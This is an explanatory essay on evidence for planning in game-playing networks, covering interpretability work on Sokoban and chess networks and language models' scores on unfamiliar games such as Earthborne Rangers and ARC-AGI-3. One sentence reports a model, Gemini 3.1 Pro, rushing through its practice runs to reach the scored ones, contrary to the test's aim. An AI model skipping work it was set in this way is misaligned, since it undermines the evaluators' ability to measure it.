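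The network may not use the information that a probe finds. Suppose a network controls a car's brakes using a camera. A probe could probably read the colour of the car in front from the early layers, because the colour was in the image, even if the braking depended only on distance. Information can also be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the problem to how researchers train the probe, which is separate from the network and does not affect its output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this on language models by removing properties such as a word's part of speech from the activations. It found that a probe's high accuracy on a property did not mean that the model was using that property.

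Removing information in this way is a causal intervention, which means changing a network's activity to see whether its behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. Researchers can set activations to zero, replace them with activations from another situation, or add a chosen pattern to them. If they made the car's network represent a red car as blue and the braking stayed the same, the colour would evidently not matter. But almost any large disturbance changes a network's output somehow, so a good experiment compares the intervention with changes of similar size that should have no particular effect.

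Researchers combined the two methods to study a network trained on the board game Othello. The network receives only the list of moves played so far and predicts the next one. Using probes, researchers could read the position on the board from its activations. They then edited the activations to represent a different position, without changing the list of moves, and the network's predictions shifted towards moves legal in the edited position. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that the network has a systematic understanding of the game and the board. That is reasonable if understanding means containing and using an accurate picture of the position, but KataGo receives the whole board as input and still misjudges rings.

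### What the Capture the Flag agent keeps track of

Jaderberg and colleagues probed the two recurrent networks of their FTW agent. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had the flag, and asked each about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. They then used logistic regression to try to predict the 200 resulting facts from the networks' activity in 4.5 million game situations.

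One fact was whether both flags were lying away from their bases. Given one situation where this was true and one where it was false, the probe ranked them correctly 91 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 70 per cent for a probe of an agent trained by ordinary self-play. Probes could read facts about the agent's own base early in training, and facts about its teammate only later. By about 200,000 games, single neurons represented some facts, including one neuron that was active only when the teammate held the flag.

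The agent therefore keeps track of the game in some detail. The probes were especially good at reading facts about the past, which the agent must have stored, since the current image no longer shows them. Their success with facts about the present is weaker evidence, because the screen displays the status of the flags. Even an untrained network might pass some of that information along, so Jaderberg and colleagues probed one for comparison.

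They also recorded which memories the agent read from its separate memory store. On indoor maps, once the agent had found the entrances to both bases, it mostly read memories it had written at those entrances. This is somewhat better evidence than a probe provides that the agent uses the information, because the agent itself reads from the store. A stronger test would be to erase those memories and see whether the agent got lost.

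None of this is much evidence of planning, because twenty frames is at most 1.3 seconds. An agent running through the doorway of the enemy base will be inside it a second later whether or not it has planned anything.

### OpenAI Five's next objective

Raiman and colleagues looked much further ahead. They trained small neural networks, which they called decoders, to predict coming events from OpenAI Five's internal state, such as the destruction of a particular tower. The number a decoder had to produce depended on how many steps away the event was:

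target = (1 − 1/900)ⁿ for an event n steps away.

With steps of 0.133 seconds, the target is 0.47 at 90 seconds before the tower falls, 0.61 at 60 seconds and 0.78 at 30 seconds. The training data came in 34-second slices, so the event often came after a slice ended. When it did, the earlier targets were based on the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice.

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games and report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. They also ran the decoders on the two games against OG. In the first, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. In the second, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower in OG's base but stopped predicting it when an enemy hero came to defend the tower.

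But information about the future is not necessarily a plan. The decoders could also predict which buildings OpenAI Five was about to lose and when one of its heroes was likely to die, and the program presumably wasn't planning either of these. Its own attacks may also have been predictable just from the state of the game. If five healthy heroes are standing near a weak tower and its defenders are dead, the tower will probably fall within a minute.

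One way to find out would be to train the same decoders on the raw game information that OpenAI Five receives. If they predicted the attacks equally well, there would be no reason to think that the internal state contained a plan. Raiman and colleagues do not report this comparison, which is particularly important because their decoders had several layers and could have computed some of the predictions themselves. They also do not report trying to change the objective in the internal state to see whether the heroes went somewhere else.

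*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) names the two possibilities. In "pre-caching", a network computes something of no present use because it will be useful later. With "breadcrumbs", what the network computes for the present also happens to help predict the future. The small language model GPT-2 used mostly breadcrumbs, though pre-caching mattered more in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also found evidence for breadcrumbs in the model Gemma 2, where features used to predict the next word contributed more to predicting later words than pre-cached features did. In Dota 2, the health of a tower and the positions of the heroes would be breadcrumbs, since the program needs them to act now and they also help predict the next minute.

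Even a comparison with the raw game information would not be conclusive. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) made such a comparison in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using several programs that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They trained a predictor to forecast a program's next five actions, and counted a forecast as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, which searches through possible futures using a learned model of the game, the predictor was right 40 per cent of the time when given only the current position and action, and 87 per cent of the time when also given the sequence of moves that MuZero had explored most.

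Chung and colleagues also tested DRC, a recurrent network that seems to plan although it has no programmed search, and IMPALA, a program that shows no sign of planning. Access to internal activity moderately improved the predictions for both. IMPALA's activity may simply have described the current position in a form the predictor could use more easily, and the same could be true of DRC's. They concluded that researchers would have to study the network's workings to tell whether DRC's activity revealed a plan.

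### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside DRC, a network that plays Sokoban. The game suits this purpose because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Like OpenAI Five, DRC learns by trial and error, without being given a model of what its actions will do. Its internal state is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers, and it updates this state three times before every action.

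Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They first asked, for each square, from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and in which direction it would next push a box off it, if at all. Probes given only the 32 numbers for a square predicted both directions far better than probes given the raw position.

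When Bush and colleagues drew the answers as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes changed as the network kept computing. In one puzzle, a direct route appeared first, then a longer one replaced it because the direct route was blocked. When they made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, which gave it 15 extra updates, the routes became better predictions of what it later did. Across different stages of training, the agents with the most readable routes also solved the most additional puzzles when given this time. If the routes only described the current position, there would be no obvious reason for them to improve while nothing on the board was moving.

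For the intervention, they built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the whole puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with random patterns of similar size. The table gives the success rates for edits to the agent's own path and edits to the path of a box, over 200 puzzles each.

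| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, random pattern | Box's path | Box's path, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, but the probe's patterns did much better in every case, so the agent's behaviour depends on these representations. The edit to the short route stayed in place at every step, so it may have worked partly by repeatedly steering the agent away from that route. Still, the agent had to complete the rest of the puzzle itself, and in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the routes represented in the network changed along with its behaviour.

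Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another DRC network and worked out much of how it builds its routes. They could read its plan without probes because certain channels, each with one number per square, represent movement in a particular direction. A high number for a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

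The network starts a route at a box or a target and extends it one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The weights that do this encode how each action changes a position, so they amount to part of a model of the game. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, allowing another route to grow. The network can therefore discard a bad plan before acting on it, as Bush and colleagues' definition requires. A probe alone could hardly show this.

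When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped 59 of these route channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The difference in the number of channels does not explain this gap, since stopping 37 randomly chosen route channels in the same way reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

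Taufeeque and colleagues could also make the agent take a different action by editing the channels, succeeding up to 99.7 per cent of the time. But that figure comes from channels that hold only the next action, so we would expect editing them to change what the agent does. The 86.3 per cent success rate for channels that hold the boxes' routes is better evidence about the plan. They found the same kinds of channel and weight in four other networks trained separately.

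### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban is a puzzle without an opponent, and researchers chose to study DRC partly because it already seemed to plan. Leela Chess Zero is a harder case, and it is closer to the famous game programs because it is modelled on AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off Leela's search and studied only the policy network. Without search, Leela plays well below the level of the best people but far better than most amateurs.

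Researchers studied how the chess network Leela handles puzzles with a single winning line. In one, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook moves to h4 and delivers checkmate. If Leela chooses the knight move because it leads to checkmate, its activations for h4 should affect the choice, although no piece will move there until White's next turn.

The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes this possible to test. Jenner and colleagues changed one detail of the position, such as where one piece stood, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose changes that made little difference to a much weaker network, to avoid those that a simple rule of thumb would pick up. Then they ran Leela on the original position but replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the changed position.

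They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move,

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that Leela gives the move. Replacing the activations for the square of the player's next move, such as h4, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average in the tenth layer. If Leela had given the correct move 50 per cent, it would now give it 13 per cent. Jenner and colleagues also took the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle, leaving out the square they had altered and the one the first move goes to. Its average effect was only 0.55, which would lower 50 per cent to about 37.

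Information about the later move must reach the decision about the first one. Leela's network has 360 "attention heads", components that carry information between squares. One of them often carried information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. That is a large effect for one number out of about 1.5 million, but in most puzzles the decision depended less on it.

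Many other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, so a rook head connects squares that a rook can move between. In puzzles where the later move was by a rook, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land. They left the rook's own path to that square intact, so the network could still represent the move but not what the rook would attack from there. In 60 per cent of puzzles, this kind of edit lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

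This is probably their best evidence of look-ahead, because it concerns the consequences of a move not yet played. It is not obvious why a network that only matched the current position to a remembered answer would depend on what a rook could do from a square it had not reached.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the player's next move from the activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. On its own, this result would leave the same doubt as the OpenAI Five decoders, since the later move might be predictable from the position. The interventions make the result much more meaningful.

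The puzzles were very unusual, however. From 900,000, Jenner and colleagues kept the 22,500 in which Leela found the solution, a weaker network did not, and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. In 83 per cent of these, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles, the opponent replied on the square where the first move had landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17 per cent. Jenner and colleagues chose difficult positions on purpose and do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They also followed only one line of play, so they could not tell whether Leela compares alternatives.

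### Longer lines and alternatives

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) searched four million puzzles and found about 600 in which Leela's preference was split between two first moves, each with its own clear continuation. Disrupting the square of the later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. Leela's choice therefore seems to depend on where both lines lead, which is closer to planning than following a single line.

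He also extended the analysis to the seventh move, which is the player's fourth when both players' moves are counted. The effects weakened with distance. A probe for the seventh move did only slightly better than one on a randomly weighted network, so this look-ahead probably extends to about seven moves. Some of the same attention heads served the third, fifth and seventh moves when the moves formed a similar pattern on the board. This suggests that the network has learned a method it can reuse further along a line, rather than a separate method for each distance.

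But the method depends heavily on the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered more in lines ending in checkmate, and another head mattered more in other lines. In some types of puzzle, no single head made much difference.

Probes could read the opponent's moves from the activations, but neither Cruz nor Jenner and colleagues found that disrupting the squares of those moves had much direct effect on Leela's choice. This is puzzling, because a chess player who looks ahead has to take the opponent's reply into account. In these puzzles the reply is often forced, so disrupting it might not change which first move is best. The network may also use the information in some indirect way that the experiments did not detect.

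Cruz says that he cannot determine whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. The two may overlap. A network that has learned patterns that apply to positions a few moves ahead, and uses them to choose its move, is looking ahead by pattern matching. The experiments make it unlikely that Leela recognises only the current position.

### Solutions that Leela discards

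Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. They fed each layer's activations directly into the final stage, which chooses a move, to see what Leela would have played if its computation had stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not at the end. Using much the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

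In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Almost half of the solutions ended in checkmate. In 97 per cent of cases, Leela estimated a higher chance of winning for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose.

A middle layer might have ranked the right move first by luck, or because it tends to favour checks. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found similar but somewhat smaller effects. A probe could predict the player's next move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. They then tested forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the single connection that carries information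 back from the later move removed the correct move from first place in 29.9 per cent of them. So look-ahead contributed to at least some of these solutions, though in most of the puzzles the move did not depend on that one connection.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a preference for safe play was overriding the solutions. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. To test this, they added a pattern to the activations near the end of the network that reduced the weight given to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. It solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. Adding random patterns helped much less.

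The preference for safety is therefore very likely part of the cause. But with the same change, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so in those cases the change was not restoring a solution that an earlier layer had favoured. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so a bolder player will solve more of them for that reason alone, which may partly explain the 71.7 per cent.

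Leela's training would not have encouraged these mistakes. The policy network learns to imitate the results of the program's search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it favoured the correct move in 99.4 per cent of them. The network seems to have learned a preference that usually works and applied it where it does not. The last layer does much of the overriding, but it greatly improves play overall. In a tournament between versions of Leela that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated about 600 points higher than the version without the last layer. With enough search, the complete program finds the forgotten solutions.

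Given these results, a missed checkmate is weak evidence that Leela cannot look ahead, because its network may have found the checkmate even though the program did not play it. Researchers who identify a planning mechanism also cannot assume that it determines what the program does.

### How general the mechanisms are

The Leela and Sokoban studies make it more plausible that OpenAI Five plans, because they show that a network can learn to look ahead without anyone programming it to. They don't show that OpenAI Five learned to do this. DRC's internal state is laid out like the Sokoban board and updates several times before each action, which makes it well suited to building a route square by square. OpenAI Five's recurrent network has no such layout, and it plays a game in which much of the map is hidden and five enemies act at once.

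The mechanisms researchers have found are also closely tied to particular games. Leela's attention heads follow the moves of rooks, bishops and knights, and its designers gave the network a list of which squares a piece could reach from each square. DRC's weights encode what happens when someone pushes a box. Taufeeque and colleagues' network solved a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board after training only on 10 × 10 boards, but they first had to multiply the weights that extend its routes by 1.4. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in an agent trained on a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

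Leela's network looks ahead in some difficult chess positions, and the result can affect which move it chooses. This goes beyond recognising familiar positions, but a general ability to plan would also have to work outside chess.

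## Learning games never seen before

A network that looks ahead in chess or Sokoban has played that game an enormous number of times. A more direct test of general ability is to give a system a game it has never played and see how well and how quickly it learns. People who discuss such tests sometimes confuse a training method that works for many games with a trained player that can handle many games.

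### One method, many players

AlphaZero and DeepMind's later program MuZero both needed a separate network for each game. MuZero learned a model of each game instead of searching with rules that programmers had supplied, so the method also worked for Atari video games. AlphaProof used a similar combination of network, search and reinforcement learning to prove theorems in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean.

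These results show that the method doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Go. It seems to work wherever a computer can supply a great deal of practice and reliably distinguish success from failure. But the results don't show that a trained player can use what it learned in one field in another.

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), groups systems by what they reuse across tasks. DreamerV3 uses the same training settings for more than 150 tasks but learns a separate policy for each. Gato uses a single network for Atari games, robotics and language. Even a shared network may just contain many separate specialised skills, so a test of transfer needs a game that was absent from training.

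The survey describes some modest successes on such games. In one study, a small model trained on two or three browser games was tested on two unfamiliar ones. It completed the first task in 26 of 30 attempts at one game and 24 of 30 at the other, while the best rival methods completed it in 19 and 12. Another study compared 120 combinations of model size, amount of data and variety of game worlds. More varied training helped in related worlds but only a little in distant ones, and skill with the controls carried over more widely than knowledge of any particular world. Good results on a new game may therefore come from familiar controls and ways of moving around rather than from an ability to work out unfamiliar rules.

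### Playing from the rules

In general game playing, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and has to play without further help from its designers. Most of these programs search through possible moves, using the rules to simulate what each move leads to. A language model could instead read the rules and work out the consequences itself.

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested four models on this with 35 games. They gave each model the rules, a position and the players' moves, and asked for the next position as a list of facts, such as which piece stands on which square. They scored each answer by

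overlap = facts in both lists / facts in either list,

where the two lists are the model's and the correct one. They also counted how often the overlap was exactly 1. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average overlap of 0.998 but got the whole position right only 85 per cent of the time. The weakest model, Llama 3.3, averaged 0.973 and was fully correct 15 per cent of the time. The stricter count matters more for planning, because one misplaced piece can spoil everything that follows.

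Across all 35 games, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a fully correct next position 95.6 per cent of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get through ten moves without a mistake about 64 per cent of the time (0.956¹⁰). Świechowski and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, and that listing the legal moves was harder than updating the position. They also replaced names such as "rook" with neutral words or random strings, so that a model could not rely on chess text from its training data. Three of the four models did well in most settings.

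Even in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro could apply a new set of rules quite reliably for a few moves, which is part of what looking ahead requires. But the experiment did not test whether the models could choose good moves, and someone can know the rules of chess perfectly and still play badly.

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had language models write the game-playing program instead. The models wrote search procedures meant to work unchanged in any game, and separate code for each game containing knowledge they worked out from its rules, such as which moves look promising. The researchers tested the search procedures in more than 400 environments against 15 established versions of the kind of tree search that AlphaGo uses. The procedure they studied most closely ranked first in all four groups of tests, which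 included games left out of its development. This is again a general method, but it still needs an exact simulator of every game. The language models supplied advice about how to play each particular game, as human designers had done for Deep Blue.

### The argument from new video games

Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, and his colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that the famous victories have given a misleading picture of progress. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises the limits they see in each main approach. Reinforcement learning produces experts in the exact games they trained on, and small changes to those games can ruin their play. Programs that plan by search are more general but need a fast, accurate simulator, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models have learned mostly from text, not from sequences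 of game situations and actions. When they succeed at well-known games, they often depend on software that people built for each game.

Togelius and colleagues propose testing whether a system can learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without a vast amount of simulated play. OpenAI Five, with its 45,000 years of practice, would fail this test. The limit on practice makes the test fairer to people, but "from scratch" can only sensibly apply to the game being learned, because a person who picks up a new video game already knows about keys, doors, enemies and gravity, and has usually played other games.

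After updating a seven-year-old game benchmark so that language models could take part, Togelius said of them: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them" (NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*). *Popular Science*'s *Humans can still beat AI at video games* gives a slightly more hopeful example in SIMA 2. This Google DeepMind system uses the Gemini language model and can play some 3D games it was not specifically trained on.

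The argument fits the record of the Go and Dota 2 programs well. Its prediction about language models is riskier. According to NYU Tandon's account, closing the gap would probably take entirely new designs and ways of learning. Three sets of experiments from 2026 bear on this prediction, and their results conflict.

### Two minutes with each game

Ying and colleagues built their collection, AI GameStore, in February 2026 from games that people already enjoy. They sampled 7,500 titles from Apple's App Store and the games shop Steam, kept popular and highly rated ones, and had a language model pick out those that would work as short games with a score. Another language model then wrote a simplified version of each. Human players tried these versions and asked for corrections until each game worked, which took about five requests per game on average. This produced 100 games, each taking about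 half an hour to make. The researchers keep 90 of them private so that developers can't train models on them.

In the study, 106 people each played ten of the games, spending two minutes on each. Seven language models that can read images played all 100 games. Because the models are slow, the game paused after every second while the model chose its actions for the next second, which was divided into five short steps. The model could also keep notes. The best model scored 8.5 on a scale where the typical person scores 100, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people to play.

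The figure of 8.5 makes the models look somewhat more uniformly bad than they were. It is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the hundredth root, and scores below 1 counted as 1. Suppose a model scores 1 on 35 games and 27 on the other 65. Its geometric mean is

1^0.35 × 27^0.65 ≈ 8.5,

although its ordinary average is about 18. The real scores had roughly this shape. On 30 to 40 per cent of the games the models made almost no progress, and on most of the others they reached 10 to 30 per cent of the human level. They even beat the typical person at a few easy games in which a simple strategy was enough.

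The models did worst on games that human raters had marked as demanding memory, planning or working out how the game behaves. That fits Togelius's argument, but such games may also be harder for models for other reasons, such as busier screens. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old. Two minutes of play is hardly enough to show how well a player learns, though it does show how the player copes with a first encounter.

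The models did much better when games paused while they were thinking. Luo and colleagues describe a comparison on four other game benchmarks in which the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 52 with pauses and 17.6 without. In another test, GPT-6.1 Sol, which needed about 19 seconds for each response, beat a faster model in five of six types of game with pauses but lost badly on average without them. Slow thinking is a disadvantage in a fast game, but it has little to do with whether a model understands the game.

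### Thirty rounds of practice

*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a longer test of learning. Language models played the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based wilderness game, 10 or 30 times in a row. The game is fairly obscure. It runs almost entirely on text and needs very little spatial reasoning, so poor vision can't explain much of a model's failure. The models had the rulebook, a card database and the map. Epoch told them that only the last fifth of their playthroughs counted and encouraged them to take notes on the earlier ones.

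The models' scores barely improved and stayed far below the score of an experienced human player, who had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. Newer models did somewhat better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started from a higher score.

Epoch traced the low scores mainly to one mechanic. The player draws from a deck of cards, and each point of "fatigue" removes a card from it. The day ends when the deck runs out, so cards serve as health, time and resources at once. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and lasted about 15 rounds a day. Random play lost 3.5 cards a round and lasted 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards a round and lasted about 7.7 rounds, a quarter of the way from random play's round count to the expert's. They kept pursuing objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that were wearing them down.

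They also made poor use of the chance to experiment. Players choose a deck before they start, and the best decks can score about twice as much as the worst. There are 32 basic types, but each model used one type for at least half of its practice runs, and some used one type for all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended its last four practice runs as quickly as it could to reach the runs that counted. A person who wanted a high score would probably have used those practice runs to try something new.

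This is better evidence about learning than a single low score would be, but the human comparison is weak because it rests on one expert's recollection and a recent near-perfect playthrough. Epoch guesses that a newcomer would score between 0 and 8 on a first attempt, and it has not yet measured how fast people improve. One playthrough takes a person two to four hours, so 30 would take 60 to 120 hours. It would be very surprising if people learned nothing in that time, but the expert's score doesn't show how much a typical person would learn.

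The models might also do better with better software. Epoch briefly let them run code and use the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, but this brought no significant gains. A guide containing everything an experienced player could think of raised scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives, which Epoch considered modest for something close to an answer key. Epoch later replaced it with a guide that had more specific step-by-step instructions, which produced a larger improvement, so the models' difficulty in using advice was partly due to the first guide. But this improvement doesn't show that the models can learn a new game on their own, because they were supposed to work out such advice from their own games.

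### From under 1 per cent to 100

The third test, ARC-AGI-3, supports the opposite conclusion. Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 as a set of short games played on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares. The player sees the grid and the available actions but is not told the rules or the goal, and has to find out by experiment what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

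ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the members of the public who completed it. A system scores 100 per cent if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. This standard is demanding because the median leaves out everyone who failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

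The best verified model scored about 0.5 per cent at the launch. The table gives later scores on ARC Prize's unpublished games, with dates from its *Results*. The "standard" test uses the same simple interface for every company's model. The other test, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, lets a model use the memory features its own company built. The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the foundation's results for the year.

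| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard | With the company's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not listed |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not listed |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Memory makes such a difference because the standard interface discards the model's reasoning and its older moves. OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July and found that the model lost its private reasoning after every action. It could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but the oldest moves disappeared as the record grew. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and summarised the record when it became too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth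 as much text.

Chollet accepted this kind of change. In *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he told The Decoder that general-purpose settings are fair if they were not developed for the test and are available to all of the model's users, although they make companies harder to compare. This seems right, because a person who forgot their reasoning after each move would also do badly, and nobody would conclude that they could not learn the game. The standard test is useful for comparing models, but it partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself.

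TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Astra had the memory features. (A harness is the software that connects a model to a test.) The objection is sound, but the headline goes too far. On the standard test alone, Astra scored 62.7 per cent to Sol's 7.8. With similar memory features, Sol reached only 38.3 per cent, on public games that seem easier for it than the private ones. The memory features contain no knowledge of the games, so most of Astra's improvement must have come from the model.

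Astra also learned quickly. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in its own compact shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and the order of steps to take. ARC Prize found that once a model grasps how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

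This is much stronger evidence of general ability than a win at Go. The games were new to the model, nobody had told it the rules, and it could not play millions of practice games. Stored answers to familiar positions would have been little help. The result is also evidence against the idea that language models need an entirely new design before they can learn unfamiliar games.

It doesn't meet Togelius's test, however. The ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Each has a definite goal and is short enough for members of the public to try about nine in a 90-minute session. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the real world's complexity and that Astra's score is not proof of general intelligence. Earthborne Rangers takes hours, and a player has to connect a disappointing score at the end with the choice of deck at the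 start. The models in Epoch's July report were also older than Astra, so the two results don't show whether the newest models can learn a long game from their own mistakes.

### Good at mathematics, poor at games

GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem in graph theory, when it scored 7.8 per cent on games that ordinary people can play. NYU Tandon describes a similar contrast in programming, where a language model can write a playable game from a single request but fail to play one. Psychologists call it a dissociation when one ability is present and a related one seems to be missing. AlphaZero showed the opposite pattern, since it mastered difficult games but could do nothing else.

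Part of the contrast came from the test, since restoring Sol's memory roughly tripled its score. Training may explain more of it. Togelius and colleagues point out that programming resembles a game with clear rules and goals and immediate feedback, and that AI companies have trained their models on it extensively. Proofs that a computer can check have the same advantages. On this view, models became good at mathematics and programming in much the same way that AlphaZero became good at Go, but across a far wider field.

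Other models show a similar split between kinds of puzzle. On ARC Prize's list for 5 November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, whose static puzzles require finding a rule from a few finished examples, and 2.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which requires finding rules by experiment. Evidently a model can be good at the first task and still be poor at the second.

The strongest models had closed the gap on these short games by November. Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 97.7 per cent with its memory features, also wrote the first version of a shooting game in about eight hours from one request, according to an Anthropic engineer whom Luo and colleagues cite. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees the same abilities behind ARC-AGI-3 and recent mathematical proofs: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. That is plausible, but people once made the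 same kind of inference from chess. Models may have improved at both because companies trained them on both. Sol found its proof of the conjecture before it could play the games well, so at that time it either lacked at least one of the abilities that the games need or could not show it.

How much weak play counts against a general capacity depends on the claim. One failure in a fair test refutes the claim that a system can learn any game that people can, and no number of successes would quite prove it. If the claim is only that the system can plan in some situations unlike those it trained on, one clear success is strong evidence, and a failure at a particular game shows little. A brilliant mathematician may play a new video game very badly for the first hour, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't plan.

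But we would expect the mathematician to improve, so the flat scores in Earthborne Rangers are more informative than Sol's 7.8 per cent. The models there could keep notes, had the rules in writing and played up to 30 times, so the interface is less likely to explain their scores. The result is fairly good evidence that models of mid-2026 were poor at learning a long game from experience, but much weaker evidence about their ability to plan in general.

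### Whose skill is it?

The software around a model can also make strong play hard to interpret. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues described a program called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema makes a model write each game's rules as code, check the code against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4 per cent on the public games with Schema, up from 13.3 per cent with the standard software and 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's memory settings. The 95.4 per cent is slightly inflated, because Sol got a second try with more time to think at any game on which it scored below 80, and the better score counted.

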